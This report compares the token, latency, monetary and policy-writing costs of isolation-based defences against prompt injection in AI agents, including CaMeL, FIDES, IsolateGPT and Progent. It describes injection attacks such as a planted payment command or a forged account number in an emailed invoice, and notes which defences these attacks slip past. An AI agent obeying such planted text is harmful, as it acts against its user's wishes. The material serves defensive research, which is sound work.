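# Latency, token and policy-writing costs of isolation-based AI agent designs

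## How isolation-based agents work and where they add cost

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that search an inbox, open a file, post a message or move money. The model picks a tool and its arguments, ordinary software runs the call, and the result returns to the model as text. Outsiders write much of that text, so someone can plant instructions in an email or on a web page that make an agent that reads them act against its user's wishes. This attack is called prompt injection, after SQL injection, in which a database runs text that a visitor typed into a form. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to natural language, which lacks the grammar that lets software tell commands from data in a database query. Models also learn to follow instructions wherever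 they appear.

Isolation-based designs leave that weakness in the model and change the architecture around it, separating untrusted content from the part of the agent that decides on actions. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses "isolation" more broadly, for boundaries around user input, tools, execution, other agents and the outside environment. The designs described here mostly guard against text that arrives through tools. These designs require extra model calls, new software, rules that someone must keep current, and answers from the user.

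### The plain loop and a poisoned invoice

Suppose a user types "Pay the invoice that Harbour Plumbing emailed me this week" to an agent with two tools, `read_emails` and `send_payment`. In a plain tool-calling agent, the undefended baseline, one model reads every tool result in its own context and chooses the next call:

1. The software sends the model the request and a description of both tools. The model answers with a call to `read_emails`.
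2. The software runs the call, adds the email to the conversation history and sends the whole history back to the model.
3. The model finds an account number and an amount in the email and asks for `send_payment`.
4. The software makes the payment and adds the confirmation to the history, and the model writes a closing message to the user.

Each turn of the loop takes one model call, and the text the model must process grows with every result. The code is short, and the software developer Simon Willison (2023) says in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that he wrote a simple version in a few dozen lines of Python.

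An attacker who can get text into that email can add a command, such as an order to transfer a further sum to another account, or can alter the account number on the invoice without changing which actions the agent takes. Nothing in the plain agent's structure stops either attack. Some of the designs below stop the added command but need a further rule to catch the altered number.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a very simple form of isolation. The model picks the tools the task needs before it reads anything untrusted, and loses access to the rest. This protects a request to summarise emails, because the model has no tool that an attacker could use to send something. It does little when the task is paying an invoice, because the user and the attacker need the same payment tool.

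### A planner that never reads the email

Willison's proposed dual-model pattern splits the agent into two models. A planner takes the user's request and decides which tools to call. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller sits between them, stores content in named variables, and shows the planner only the names.

For the invoice, the planner requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The planner then calls the quarantined model to extract the payment details from `$VAR1`, which adds a model call that the plain agent does not make. The controller stores the answer as `$VAR2`, and the planner requests a payment using `$VAR2` without receiving any of the email's text. An extra command in the email therefore reaches only a model that cannot act on it. In Willison's design, the controller may show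 the planner the quarantined model's answer only if the controller can verify it, for example when the answer is a choice from a fixed set of categories.

He expected the design to make software much more complicated and the user experience worse. The complexity also affects security, because a later feature that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection.

The pattern has another weakness. The quarantined model still reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can make it return the wrong account number, and the planner will pay that account. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed this out in 2025 and proposed CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning") as a remedy. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes it, the planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.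 For the invoice it might write:

```
email = read_emails(sender="Harbour Plumbing")
bill = query_quarantined_llm("Find the payment details", email,
                             output_schema=Invoice)
send_payment(recipient=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program piece by piece and tracks where each value came from. Since `bill` comes from `email`, and outsiders can write emails, the interpreter treats the account number as untrusted. Before it runs `send_payment`, it checks a policy, which is a rule on when a tool may run and with what data. If the number belongs to a payee the user already trusts, the payment can go ahead. Otherwise the system can stop and ask the user.

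Each of these steps adds model calls or human work. Writing the program takes a capable model. Extracting the details takes a quarantined call, though Willison quotes the designers' suggestion that a smaller, cheaper model could do this, perhaps on the user's own machine. Someone has to build the interpreter and write the policy for `send_payment`, and the system has to ask the user about a new supplier. The design also limits what the agent can do. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. If the email contains only a note that the invoice is in a shared folder, the planner never receives that information, so it can't add a step to look there.

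### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, keeps the step-by-step loop and attaches a label to every piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. The integrity part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality part can be the set of people allowed to read the data. When the agent derives a value *z* from *x* and *y*, the new label is the join of the old ones:

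ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

For integrity, any result derived even partly from untrusted data is itself untrusted. For confidentiality, only people allowed to read both sources may read a result that combines them. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of the two.

The agent's context has a label too, and it starts out trusted. When `read_emails` returns the invoice, code wrapped around the tool labels the fields, perhaps marking the sender's address as trusted and the body as untrusted. FIDES then hides only the fields that would lower the standing of the context. The planner sees the address and, in place of the body, a variable name. Here it has a choice that CaMeL's planner lacks:

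- It can send the variable to a quarantined model and get back another variable holding the account number and amount. This takes a quarantined call and another turn of the planner, and the context stays trusted.
- It can ask the quarantined model a question with a tightly limited answer, such as whether the email contains an invoice at all, and then look at the answer. A yes or no carries one bit, too little for a planted instruction, so a policy may accept it as a basis for action.
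- It can open the email and read it. From then on its context counts as untrusted, and a policy that demands a trusted context will block the payment.

In banking tasks, opening the source document is often the natural step. Costa and colleagues found that many of FIDES's failures on these tasks occurred because the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions, and the system then refused the transaction, as designed.

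Even when the planner doesn't read the email, the outcome depends on how strict the policy is. A policy that checks only the decision to pay will let a forged account number through. One that also requires trusted arguments will block the forgery, but it will block the genuine invoice too unless the account number can come from a safer source, such as a list of saved payees. The designers had to supply the policies, the wrappers that assign labels, and a hand-tuned system message with worked examples to show the model how to handle variables.

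### A separate space for each app

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different risk, that third-party apps running inside one assistant can read each other's data and steer each other's behaviour. It gives each app its own process, model and memory, together called a spoke. A central hub handles all traffic between the user and the spokes.

The invoice request goes to the hub, where a planning model selects the apps it needs, say the banking app with help from the email app. With the user's permission, the hub starts the banking spoke and passes on the request. The spoke's own model then makes a second plan, which requires an email. The spoke cannot contact the email app directly, so it requests the email function from the hub, receives the required message format, and sends a message in that format for the hub to relay. The email spoke's model reads the invoice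 and returns the details through the hub. Under the basic protocol, the user consents when the banking spoke requests the function, when it sends the message, and when the answer comes back. The payment also needs consent because it is irreversible.

Users can shorten this process by granting standing permissions, and software can check simple data types such as dates and whole numbers without asking anyone. A person still has to review free text. To help with that review, the dialog box shows whether the hub's plan included the exchange.

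The protection works at the border between apps. A command hidden in the invoice can mislead the email app's model, which reads the text and can use that app's tools, but the command can reach the payment tool only through the hub. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks within a single app from their scope. A forged account number in the correct format would also pass the hub's checks, so only the user is likely to notice it. In addition to the repeated planning and consent dialogs, IsolateGPT requires every app developer to declare a request and response format for each function the app shares. Its designers assume that someone reviews those formats before the app reaches the store.

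### Rules at the tool call, with the agent left as it is

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a lighter design for comparison, which lets the model read the email. It places a checkpoint between an existing agent and its tools. A policy lists which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the checkpoint blocks any call that no rule covers.

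When the user asks for the invoice to be paid, a model writes the first policy from that request alone. The policy might allow `read_emails` for messages from Harbour Plumbing and `send_payment` to any recipient. The agent then reads the email in its own context, as the plain agent does. Without seeing the email, a model decides whether the policy needs an update. If an update is needed, another model call drafts a new policy with the email in view. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the two policies. The new one takes effect automatically only if it allows no calls that the old one didn't. Otherwise it needs approval, which the deployer can assign to a person or to a standing rule.

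In the invoice task, the update would probably restrict payments to the account in the email, and the checkpoint would then block an extra transfer to any other account. The agent receives an error message and tries again, which takes another turn. A forged account number is harder to stop, because restricting an open permission to the attacker's account counts as a narrowing and needs no approval. Shi and colleagues accept that Progent does not defend against this kind of attack, which stays within the privileges the task requires. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent does nothing about attacks on the agent's written answers, and that its updates depend on a model filtering out planted instructions. The solver largely resolves the second problem, provided that whoever approves the wider policies reads them first.

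### Four groups of cost

The expenses in these walk-throughs fall into four groups, which come due at different times and to different people.

| Design | Computation per task | Code written once | Policies maintained as tools change | The user's time and attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Writing the program; quarantined calls | Interpreter and a rewritten agent | Rules for tools and trusted recipients | Approval when untrusted data reaches a guarded tool |
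| FIDES | Extra planner turns; quarantined calls | Labelling wrappers and a new planner | Labels for data fields; rules for tools | Approval or failure when a check blocks a call |
| IsolateGPT | Planning in the hub and again in each app | Hub, spokes and message protocol | Message formats; permissions | Consent to exchanges between apps and to irreversible actions |
| Progent | Writing and updating rules; retries | A library or proxy | General rules written by hand | Approval of wider permissions |

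*Computation per task* covers model calls, tokens and waiting time, and recurs with every request. It is usually expressed as an overhead factor, the isolated agent's computation divided by the plain agent's on the same tasks. The amount of *code written once* depends heavily on what a developer already has. In Narisetty and colleagues' comparison, the dual-model pattern requires rebuilding an existing agent, CaMeL requires rewriting it and FIDES requires adopting a new planner, whereas Progent can run as a proxy in front of an unchanged agent. Work on *policies* continues for as long as the agent is in use, because each new tool or data source may need a label or a rule.

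The added work for the user is the hardest to measure. The simplest measure is approval load, the number of times a person must approve an action for the agent to finish its tasks. Willison warned that people who face constant requests learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and at that point the approvals take up time without protecting anyone. Agents without isolation usually need approvals too. Kolluri and colleagues point to GitHub's coding assistant in Visual Studio Code, which runs read-only tools by itself and asks before using others. An isolated agent that can prove some of its actions safe may ask less often.

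Designers can also replace one kind of cost with another. Progent uses model calls so that nobody has to write rules for every task. Kolluri and colleagues let the agent ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains ten errands, the user is interrupted once instead of ten times, but has to judge the whole email.

### What AgentDojo scores

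Most of the published evidence on these designs comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office suite, a bank, a Slack workspace and a travel agency. It contains 97 user tasks and pairs them with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. In one banking task, which closely resembles the invoice example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file.

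Each task has a function that checks the model's final output and the state of the simulated environment before and after the run, then returns a pass or a fail. From these results, AgentDojo computes the share of tasks solved when there is no attack, the share of security cases in which the agent solves the task with no harmful side effects, and the share of security cases in which the attacker succeeds.

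An agent that pays the right bill after three model calls therefore scores the same as one that pays it after thirty. Each task includes a reference sequence of tool calls, which could be used to measure wasted steps, but its purpose is to help place the injections where the agent will read them. Writing an interpreter or labelling an inbox happens before the run begins and does not show up in the environment's state. Later work has largely used the same measures. For example, *StepGuard* (2026), which puts a guard model in front of each tool call, reports attack success and task success on AgentDojo.

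Approvals are left out for another reason, because the benchmark has no user to ask. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this skews the usual comparison. Researchers typically count a task as failed when an isolated agent would have needed approval, then compare that result with a plain agent whose actions all go through as if someone had approved them. Part of the task success that isolation appears to lose therefore reflects a need for approval that was scored as failure.

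## Estimating the extra tokens and waiting time from the design

An agent's design largely determines the input to each model call, so a developer can estimate the computation per task before running the agent. Computation is usually measured in tokens, fragments of text that average a little less than one English word. Providers charge more for output tokens, which the model generates, than for input tokens, which it receives. An agent that works through emails or web pages usually receives far more tokens than it generates, so the estimate starts with input.

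### Counting what each model reads

Suppose the user asks for the amount due in each of *n* emails, each *d* tokens long. A plain tool-calling agent begins every call with the same *S* tokens, which hold its instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. If it opens the emails one at a time, its first call reads *S* tokens, the next reads *S* + *d*, and the last, which writes the answer, reads *S* + *nd*. The *n* + 1 calls add up to:

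plain agent, one email at a time = (n + 1)S + d·n(n + 1)/2

The total grows with the square of *n*, because the agent rereads the first email on every later call. Many models can request several tool results in one turn, though. An agent that does so opens all the emails after its first call and reads them together in its second:

plain agent, all emails at once = 2S + nd

In a design like CaMeL, the planner reads a prompt of *P* tokens and writes a program. *P* is normally larger than *S*, because the prompt has to explain the restricted programming language as well as the tools. If the program fails, perhaps because it asks for a field that a tool doesn't return, the planner tries again, and *r* counts its attempts. The quarantined model then reads each email once, in a separate call with *q* tokens of instructions:

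isolated agent ≈ rP + n(q + d)

The following example uses invented round numbers. It assumes ten emails of 500 tokens each, with *S* = 2,000, *P* = 6,000 and *q* = 300.

| Agent | Calculation | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, one email at a time | 11 × 2,000 + 500 × 55 | 49,500 |
| Plain, all emails at once | 2 × 2,000 + 10 × 500 | 9,000 |
| Isolated, one plan | 6,000 + 10 × 800 | 14,000 |
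| Isolated, four plans | 4 × 6,000 + 10 × 800 | 32,000 |

With one plan, the isolated agent has an overhead factor of 0.28 relative to an agent that reads emails one at a time, and 1.56 relative to one that reads them all at once. With four plans, the factors rise to 0.65 and 3.6. Isolation can therefore reduce or increase overhead, and an overhead factor means little unless the publisher states how the baseline agent reads its documents and how often the planner had to start again.

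The number of extra tokens depends on how many documents the agent reads and how long they are. With a single email, the isolated agent reads 6,800 tokens and the plain agent 4,500. With three or more emails, an isolated agent that plans only once reads fewer tokens than the one-at-a-time loop. With ten emails, it still reads fewer even if the planner fails up to five times before succeeding. Compared with the agent that reads everything at once, each further email adds *q* more tokens for the isolated agent, because every quarantined call needs its own instructions. Those instructions make up a smaller share of the total when the documents are long. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, and for ten pages of that length the factor falls from 1.56 to 1.17.

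Long tool descriptions favour the isolated agent, because its planner reads them only once if it succeeds first time, while even the fastest plain agent reads them twice. Anthropic's own browser tools add about 6,600 tokens to a request, according to its price page. If *S* and *P* both rise by that amount, the agent that reads all the emails at once uses 22,200 tokens and the isolated agent uses 20,600.

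The formula for the isolated agent assumes that the planner writes a whole program in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) contrasts this static plan with a variant in which the planner writes one line per turn and saves each result in a variable. FIDES also works step by step. With ten emails, the planner might take one turn to open each email, another to send it to the quarantined model, and a last one to finish, for a total of 21 turns. If every turn repeats a prompt of 2,000 tokens and adds 50 tokens of commands and variable names to the history, the planner reads 52,500 tokens. The quarantined calls bring the total to 60,500, more than any agent in the table. Hiding the emails keeps the history short, but the extra turns add more tokens than this saves.

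These differences make any single multiplier for isolation unreliable. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a paper from the security company SentinelAI, Tallam and Miller (2025) write that splitting the agent into two models "effectively doubles" the number of model calls. But in the ten-email example, the isolated agent with one plan makes eleven calls, while the plain agent makes eleven if it reads one email at a time and two if it reads them all at once. For the Harbour Plumbing invoice, the plain agent makes three calls, while a CaMeL run whose first program works needs only two, one to write the program and one to extract the details.

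### What the formulas leave out

The plain agent's last call writes the answer to the user. A CaMeL program can print a list of ten amounts itself, but a fluent summary of ten emails takes another quarantined call, whose input must include the extracts or the emails again. The formulas also treat every planning attempt as equally long, but the planner's prompt grows after each failure because it must include the failed program and the error message. If each failure adds 1,000 tokens, the second, third and fourth attempts use 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 extra tokens, and the four-plan total rises from 32,000 to 38,000.

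Output tokens are the largest omission. A request to open an email might take 50 tokens and a short program 500, and a model that reasons at length before answering can write far more. Output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens, and the user has to wait while the model generates them one after another.

### Waiting for the answer

Waiting time depends on which calls must follow one another. The plain agent that opens emails singly cannot make its next call until the last one ends, so it takes (*n* + 1) times the length of a call. An isolated agent takes *r* planning calls, one after another, and then the quarantined calls. Since none of the ten emails affects how the model should read the others, those calls can run at the same time:

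- one after another: r × planning time + n × reading time
- in parallel: r × planning time + the slowest reading time

Suppose, again for illustration, that a plain call takes two seconds, writing a program takes six, and extracting an amount takes one. The plain agent takes 22 seconds if it reads ten emails one at a time and four seconds if it reads them all at once. With one plan, the isolated agent takes 16 seconds if the quarantined calls run one after another and seven if they run in parallel. With four plans, those times rise to 34 and 25 seconds. Parallel calls shorten the reading but not the repeated planning, because each new attempt has to wait for the previous error.

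Tallam and Miller warn that reviewing ten emails can take more than ten seconds, too long for a customer-service chatbot. They base this on response times of one to two seconds for GPT-4, a model from 2023, and the estimate holds only if the calls run one after another. CaMeL's interpreter runs its program one step at a time, so developers who want emails read in parallel have to add that themselves.

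Parallel reading has limits too. The program has to wait for the slowest call, and if one call in ten is unusually slow, a batch of ten contains at least one slow call about 65% of the time. Some tasks also have a fixed order. If the first email names the supplier whose record the agent must open next, the agent has to read the email before it can open the record.

### From tokens to money

The one-at-a-time agent has a high token count in the table because it reads the same text again and again, but prompt caching avoids most of the repeated processing. Before a model writes anything, it converts the prompt into a large set of internal numbers, which the provider can store and reuse for later requests. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a later request must begin with exactly the same text, and by default an entry expires after five minutes without use. Caching works well for a plain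 agent because each call repeats the previous one and adds something at the end.

In November 2026 Anthropic listed its Claude Opus 5.5 model at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Storing input in the five-minute cache cost $5 per million tokens, and reading it back cost $0.20. Over its eleven calls, the one-at-a-time agent stores 7,000 new tokens in the cache and reads 42,500 from it, so caching cuts its input bill from 19.8 cents to 4.4 cents.

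Prompt caching does not help the quarantined calls, because they share only their 300 tokens of instructions and Anthropic does not cache prompts shorter than 512 tokens on its current models. Even with longer instructions, ten calls sent at the same moment would all miss the cache, because an entry becomes available only when the first response begins. A developer could send one call first and the other nine once its response begins, but this would lengthen the wait.

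Isolation can also save money by letting a cheaper model do the reading, as the CaMeL paper suggests. Anthropic recommends Claude Haiku 5.5 for tasks such as extraction. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, it costs $0.10 per million input tokens, a fortieth of the Opus price. The table gives the input cost of the ten-email task in cents, starting with an empty cache.

| Agent | Opus 5.5, no caching | Opus 5.5, caching | Opus 5.5 plans with caching, Haiku 5.5 reads |
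|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one email at a time | 19.8 | 4.4 | – |
| Plain, all emails at once | 3.6 | 3.5 | – |
| Isolated, one plan | 5.6 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Isolated, four plans | 12.8 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

With caching and a single model, isolation costs more than either plain agent. If Haiku reads the emails, isolation costs slightly less than both, even with four plans. This comparison makes isolation look somewhat better than it should, because a small model may misread more emails. The developer of a plain agent could also send documents to a small model, though that would mean building much of the dual-model pattern.

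Caching also makes output the main cost of a failed plan. Rereading the planner's 6,000-token prompt from the cache costs about a tenth of a cent, whereas writing another 500-token program costs a cent. Four such programs cost four cents, more than all the input of the cheapest four-plan agent. The pattern is not specific to Anthropic's prices. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, $1 per million tokens read from the cache, and $0.10 per million input tokens for its small GPT-6 Luna model.

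Measurements on real agents support the idea that caching saves more money than time. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran plain research agents on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They ran 40 sessions for each combination of model and caching method, with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions. With the best method for each model, caching cut the cost of a session by 41% to 80%. It cut the wait for the first token of a response by only 6% to 31%, and that wait excludes the time taken to write the rest. Caching everything, including tool results, made GPT-4o about 9% slower to respond. Most of the savings came from the long instructions, so the experiment is weaker evidence for agents like the one in the example, where repeated emails make up over half of the input.

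A defence that changes the list of tools partway through a task can lose these savings. Anthropic places tool descriptions at the start of the cached text, so removing one invalidates the cache for everything after it. The simple filter in AgentDojo removes the tools a task doesn't need, so the model would have to process its instructions again, though the shorter list saves some tokens.

### Reusing plans

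Tallam and Miller propose three ways to reduce CaMeL's token use and waiting time: storing plans that are known to be safe, replacing some quarantined calls with ordinary parsers, and putting many documents into one quarantined call. Each reduces a different part of the isolated agent's formula. They report that the first two together can reduce tokens and waiting time by "up to 50 percent". That figure comes from the company's internal tests, and the paper doesn't describe the tasks, models or baseline.

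The formula at least shows what such a cut would require. If a share *h* of requests can use a stored plan, and parsers can handle a share *p* of documents, the average input becomes:

(1 − h)rP + (1 − p)n(q + d)

When half of the requests repeat and half of the documents have a fixed format, the total halves. An accounts department that files the same expense report every day might achieve this reduction, but a general assistant whose users rarely repeat a request would not.

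Tallam and Miller propose looking up stored plans by a hash of the user's prompt, a short code computed from its exact wording. "Summarise my inbox" and "Summarise my emails" then count as different requests, which is safe but limits reuse. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) tests a looser method on agents without isolation. A small model reduces each request to a keyword, such as "mean calculation". If the store holds a plan under that keyword, a small planner adapts it to the new request. Otherwise, a large planner writes a new plan. If the run succeeds, the system removes names and numbers from the new plan and stores it as a template.

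Across their tests, this cut costs by 50% on average and kept 97% of the accuracy of an agent that always used the large planner. On 100 questions about company finances, it found a stored plan for 46 and reduced total running time by 27%. Making new templates used up some of the time saved, at about four seconds each. Because the store starts empty, early questions match less often. In a separate run on the same set, only 14% of the first fifth of questions matched a stored plan, and the overall rate reached 48% by the end.

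When Zhang and colleagues accepted keywords that were merely similar, the share of reused plans rose from 46% to 64% and the cost halved again, but accuracy fell from 85.5% to 77%. In an isolated agent, a wrong match would mean running a program written for another request, and only the policies could stop a harmful step.

Their templates also pose a problem for isolation because they come from records of earlier runs. In an email agent, those records contain text that outsiders wrote, and a planted instruction that survived into a template could reach the planner on a later, unrelated task. CaMeL could safely store only programs that the planner wrote before any untrusted content arrived. It could not then learn from what happened during the run, so it may not get all of the savings that Zhang and colleagues measured.

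### Parsers and batches

A parser is ordinary code that extracts fields from text with a known structure, such as an invoice in a standard data format. Using a parser for these documents eliminates the quarantined call, along with its tokens and waiting time. It also removes a security risk, because a parser cannot follow instructions hidden in a document. It will still copy a forged account number from the correct field, so the payment needs the same policy as before. In the ten-email example, parsers for half of the emails would lower the one-plan total from 14,000 tokens to 10,000. Parsers would not help with invoices that suppliers describe in their own words, and someone has to write a parser for each format and repair it when the format changes.

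Batching still uses the model but gives it all ten emails in one call. The instructions then appear once instead of ten times, which saves 2,700 tokens and brings the one-plan total to 11,300. Batching also saves time if the ten calls would otherwise run in sequence. If they could run in parallel, it may slow the task down, because one call has to produce all ten answers.

This saving weakens security. A malicious email in a shared call can change the answers about the other nine, including the genuine invoices, whereas in a separate call it can affect only its own answer. Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, put one malicious question into batches of five and found that it could alter other answers in every model they tested, with average success rates between 63% and 97%. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025. Adding an instruction to treat each question independently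 cut the rate to under 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but helped much less with small open models.

Batching can also make labels more restrictive, because every answer from a shared call takes the joined label of all ten documents. One confidential document then restricts all ten answers, and policies may block actions that separate calls would have allowed.

### Labels in systems of many agents

Restrictions spread in the same way when several agents exchange information, which adds overhead that the single-planner formulas don't include. In November 2026, Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Their agents keep every label they receive and pass it on with whatever they send, so one sensitive tool result can gradually restrict much of the system. Dividing the work among more agents slows the spread, because fewer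 tool calls share a context with the sensitive data.

More agents also need more supervision. Gregory and colleagues use the number of channels between agents that a security system would have to monitor as a proxy for enforcement overhead. If every agent can contact every other, *k* agents have *k*(*k* − 1)/2 channels, which gives ten channels for five agents and 190 for twenty. A random network in which each possible channel exists with a probability of 30% has 70% fewer channels on average, or about 57 for twenty agents. In the simulation, it limited the spread of labels almost as well as the full network.

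The simulation contains no language model, and its tasks are randomly generated chains of tool calls. Nothing in it uses tokens or takes time, so it can compare network layouts but cannot produce an overhead factor. Counting channels also gives every channel the same weight. Software can compare two labels almost instantly, but a quarantined call may take seconds and a human approval hours, so a sparse network with a few heavily used channels could have more overhead than a dense one. Gregory and colleagues leave measurements on real agents to future work.

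## Overheads that designers measured on their own systems

Several teams have run their own isolation-based agents on language models and recorded the time, tokens or money they used. Each team chose its own tasks and comparison agent, so the overhead factors can't be used to rank the designs. The breakdowns consistently show that most of the extra computation goes into planning and rereading instructions, and very little into label checks or separate processes.

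### IsolateGPT on GPT-4

Wu and colleagues made one of the earliest sets of measurements, using the June 2023 version of GPT-4. For comparison they built VanillaGPT, which has the same features as IsolateGPT but runs every app in one shared context. Both systems answered 103 queries from four benchmarks by LangChain, a software framework for building agents. The queries ask the system to:

- extract details from an email, without any app (42 queries)
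- type a given string with a single typewriting app (20 queries)
- type a string with a set of 26 apps, one for each letter of the alphabet (20 queries)
- answer questions about linked data tables, for which apps have to exchange results (21 queries)

| Type of query | VanillaGPT, mean seconds | IsolateGPT, mean seconds | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 | 21.4 | 1.10 |
| One app | 32.0 | 39.2 | 1.22 |
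| Several apps | 30.3 | 65.3 | 2.16 |
| Several apps exchanging results | 24.7 | 49.3 | 1.99 |

On queries that used apps, the two systems gave equally accurate answers. Wu and colleagues emphasise that 78 of the 103 queries (75.73%) stayed within 30% of VanillaGPT's time. That share depends heavily on the mix of queries, because 42 of them use no app and so involve little isolation. For the 61 queries that do use apps, the reported figures show only that at least 36 stayed within 30%.

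Isolation more than doubled the time for some queries. Wu and colleagues report overheads of 1.24 times at the 90th percentile and 1.80 times at the 95th. These must refer to added time, since a quarter of the queries had overheads above 30%, so the totals were 2.24 and 2.80 times VanillaGPT's. Weighting the averages in the table by the number of queries gives an added time of 56% for the whole set and 77% for queries with apps.

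The team also timed each component. With one app, VanillaGPT spent 29.9 seconds planning, while IsolateGPT spent 2.8 seconds planning in the hub and 34.0 in the app's spoke. This 6.9-second difference accounts for nearly all of IsolateGPT's 7.2 extra seconds. With several apps, IsolateGPT doubled planning time from 28.1 to 56.2 seconds and raised the time spent looking up stored information about the user and past conversations from 1.6 to 7.7 seconds. Running the apps took a few thousandths of a second. Real apps that search the web or query a bank would take longer in both systems, which would lower the overhead factor but not the number of extra seconds.

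Planning takes longer as the number of apps grows. Queries that needed one or two of the letter apps took 49% longer in IsolateGPT, while those that needed six to ten took 138% longer. The hub has to search all the available apps, and each spoke's planner then receives a list of every function in the system in case it needs one.

Two features of the test affect these times in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues started every query with new spokes that held no data, whereas in daily use the spokes would keep running and remember earlier requests. This would reduce the times only modestly. In the queries with several apps, memory lookups account for 6.1 of the 35.0 extra seconds, so removing that extra work would still leave an average of 59 seconds, almost twice VanillaGPT's time.

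The test software also granted every permission automatically, so the measured times don't include waiting for a user to respond. An exchange between apps requires three consents. If a user took three seconds over each, that would add nine seconds, more than isolation added to the average single-app query.

Wu and colleagues calculated cost on only a tenth of the queries, and found that IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much. They expected cheaper models to reduce the added cost, and noted that a newer version of GPT-4o cost about a twelfth as much as the model they had tested. Lower prices reduce the extra cost per query, but the ratio stays the same if the token counts do.

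Outside reviewers for NDSS, a computer security conference, awarded the code a badge for reproducing the paper's results. The timing test that the team prepared for them covered only the 21 questions about linked data, because running all four benchmarks would have cost hundreds of dollars.

### Variable passing and security-aware planning

Hiding untrusted content from the planner, which IsolateGPT does not do, has a cost of its own. At Microsoft, Kolluri and colleagues estimated it by comparing three agents on AgentDojo:

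- Basic-IFC adds labels and policy checks to the plain loop. (IFC stands for information-flow control.) Its model reads untrusted content directly.
- FIDES adds variables and a quarantined model.
- PRUDENTIA, their own design, extends FIDES. It tells the planner the policy of each tool, makes it write down a plan before it opens a variable, and lets it ask the user to vouch for the contents.

Comparing Basic-IFC with FIDES therefore shows how much variable passing adds, and comparing FIDES with PRUDENTIA shows how much security-aware planning adds. The cost tables don't include an undefended agent, but Basic-IFC is probably similar to one because it uses the same system message, completed the same share of tasks, and needs no model calls to check labels.

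The following averages per task are for GPT-4o, the only model with complete figures.

| Tasks | Agent | Input tokens | Of which cached | Output tokens | US cents | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Basic-IFC | 2,880 | 1,785 | 571 | 1.07 | 4.5 |
| Travel | FIDES | 16,537 | 13,955 | 887 | 3.28 | 7.7 |
| Travel | PRUDENTIA | 37,249 | 32,581 | 1,050 | 6.29 | 9.1 |
| Office | Basic-IFC | 4,273 | 1,992 | 218 | 1.04 | 3.0 |
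| Office | FIDES | 8,552 | 6,069 | 291 | 1.67 | 4.1 |
| Office | PRUDENTIA | 22,423 | 17,830 | 541 | 3.92 | 5.7 |

The factors are larger for banking, where the cost per task rises from 0.38 cents with Basic-IFC to 1.54 cents with FIDES and 3.86 cents with PRUDENTIA. For the Slack tasks, it rises from 0.51 cents to 2.21 and 4.72 cents. Across the four groups, FIDES costs 1.6 to 4.3 times as much as Basic-IFC, and PRUDENTIA costs 3.8 to 10.3 times as much.

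Variable passing adds tokens in two ways. FIDES needs a long system message to explain how variables work and when to open one, and the planner processes it again on every turn. FIDES also needs more turns, because each question to the quarantined model is a separate tool call. The system message forbids asking for two things at once, so paying the Harbour Plumbing invoice would take separate questions for the account number and the amount.

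PRUDENTIA has an even longer message, with rules for weighing a request for the user's endorsement against later requests for approval. Its planner must call a planning tool at the start, whenever new information changes the plan, and before it opens a variable. The tool returns only an acknowledgement, but each call can take a full turn in which the model reprocesses the conversation.

Dividing input tokens by the number of turns separates the effect of longer prompts from that of extra turns. In banking tasks, Basic-IFC used about 360 input tokens per turn, FIDES 1,710 and PRUDENTIA 3,640. PRUDENTIA took only 37% more turns than FIDES, so most of its extra input came from longer prompts. Office tasks have the smallest overhead factors, probably because Basic-IFC, a plain loop, has to keep long emails and documents in its context, while FIDES and PRUDENTIA can leave them in variables.

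Much of the additional input is billed at the discounted rate for cached input because the instructions don't change. In travel tasks, the cached share of the input rises from 62% for Basic-IFC to 84% for FIDES and 87% for PRUDENTIA. The cost figures imply a 50% discount on cached input, and providers now offer larger discounts. At the Claude Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, with new input charged at the rate for writing it to the cache, the same travel tokens would cost 1.7 cents for Basic-IFC, 3.3 cents for FIDES and 5.1 cents for PRUDENTIA. The factors relative to Basic-IFC would fall from 3.1 to 1.9 for FIDES and from 5.9 to 2.9 for PRUDENTIA.

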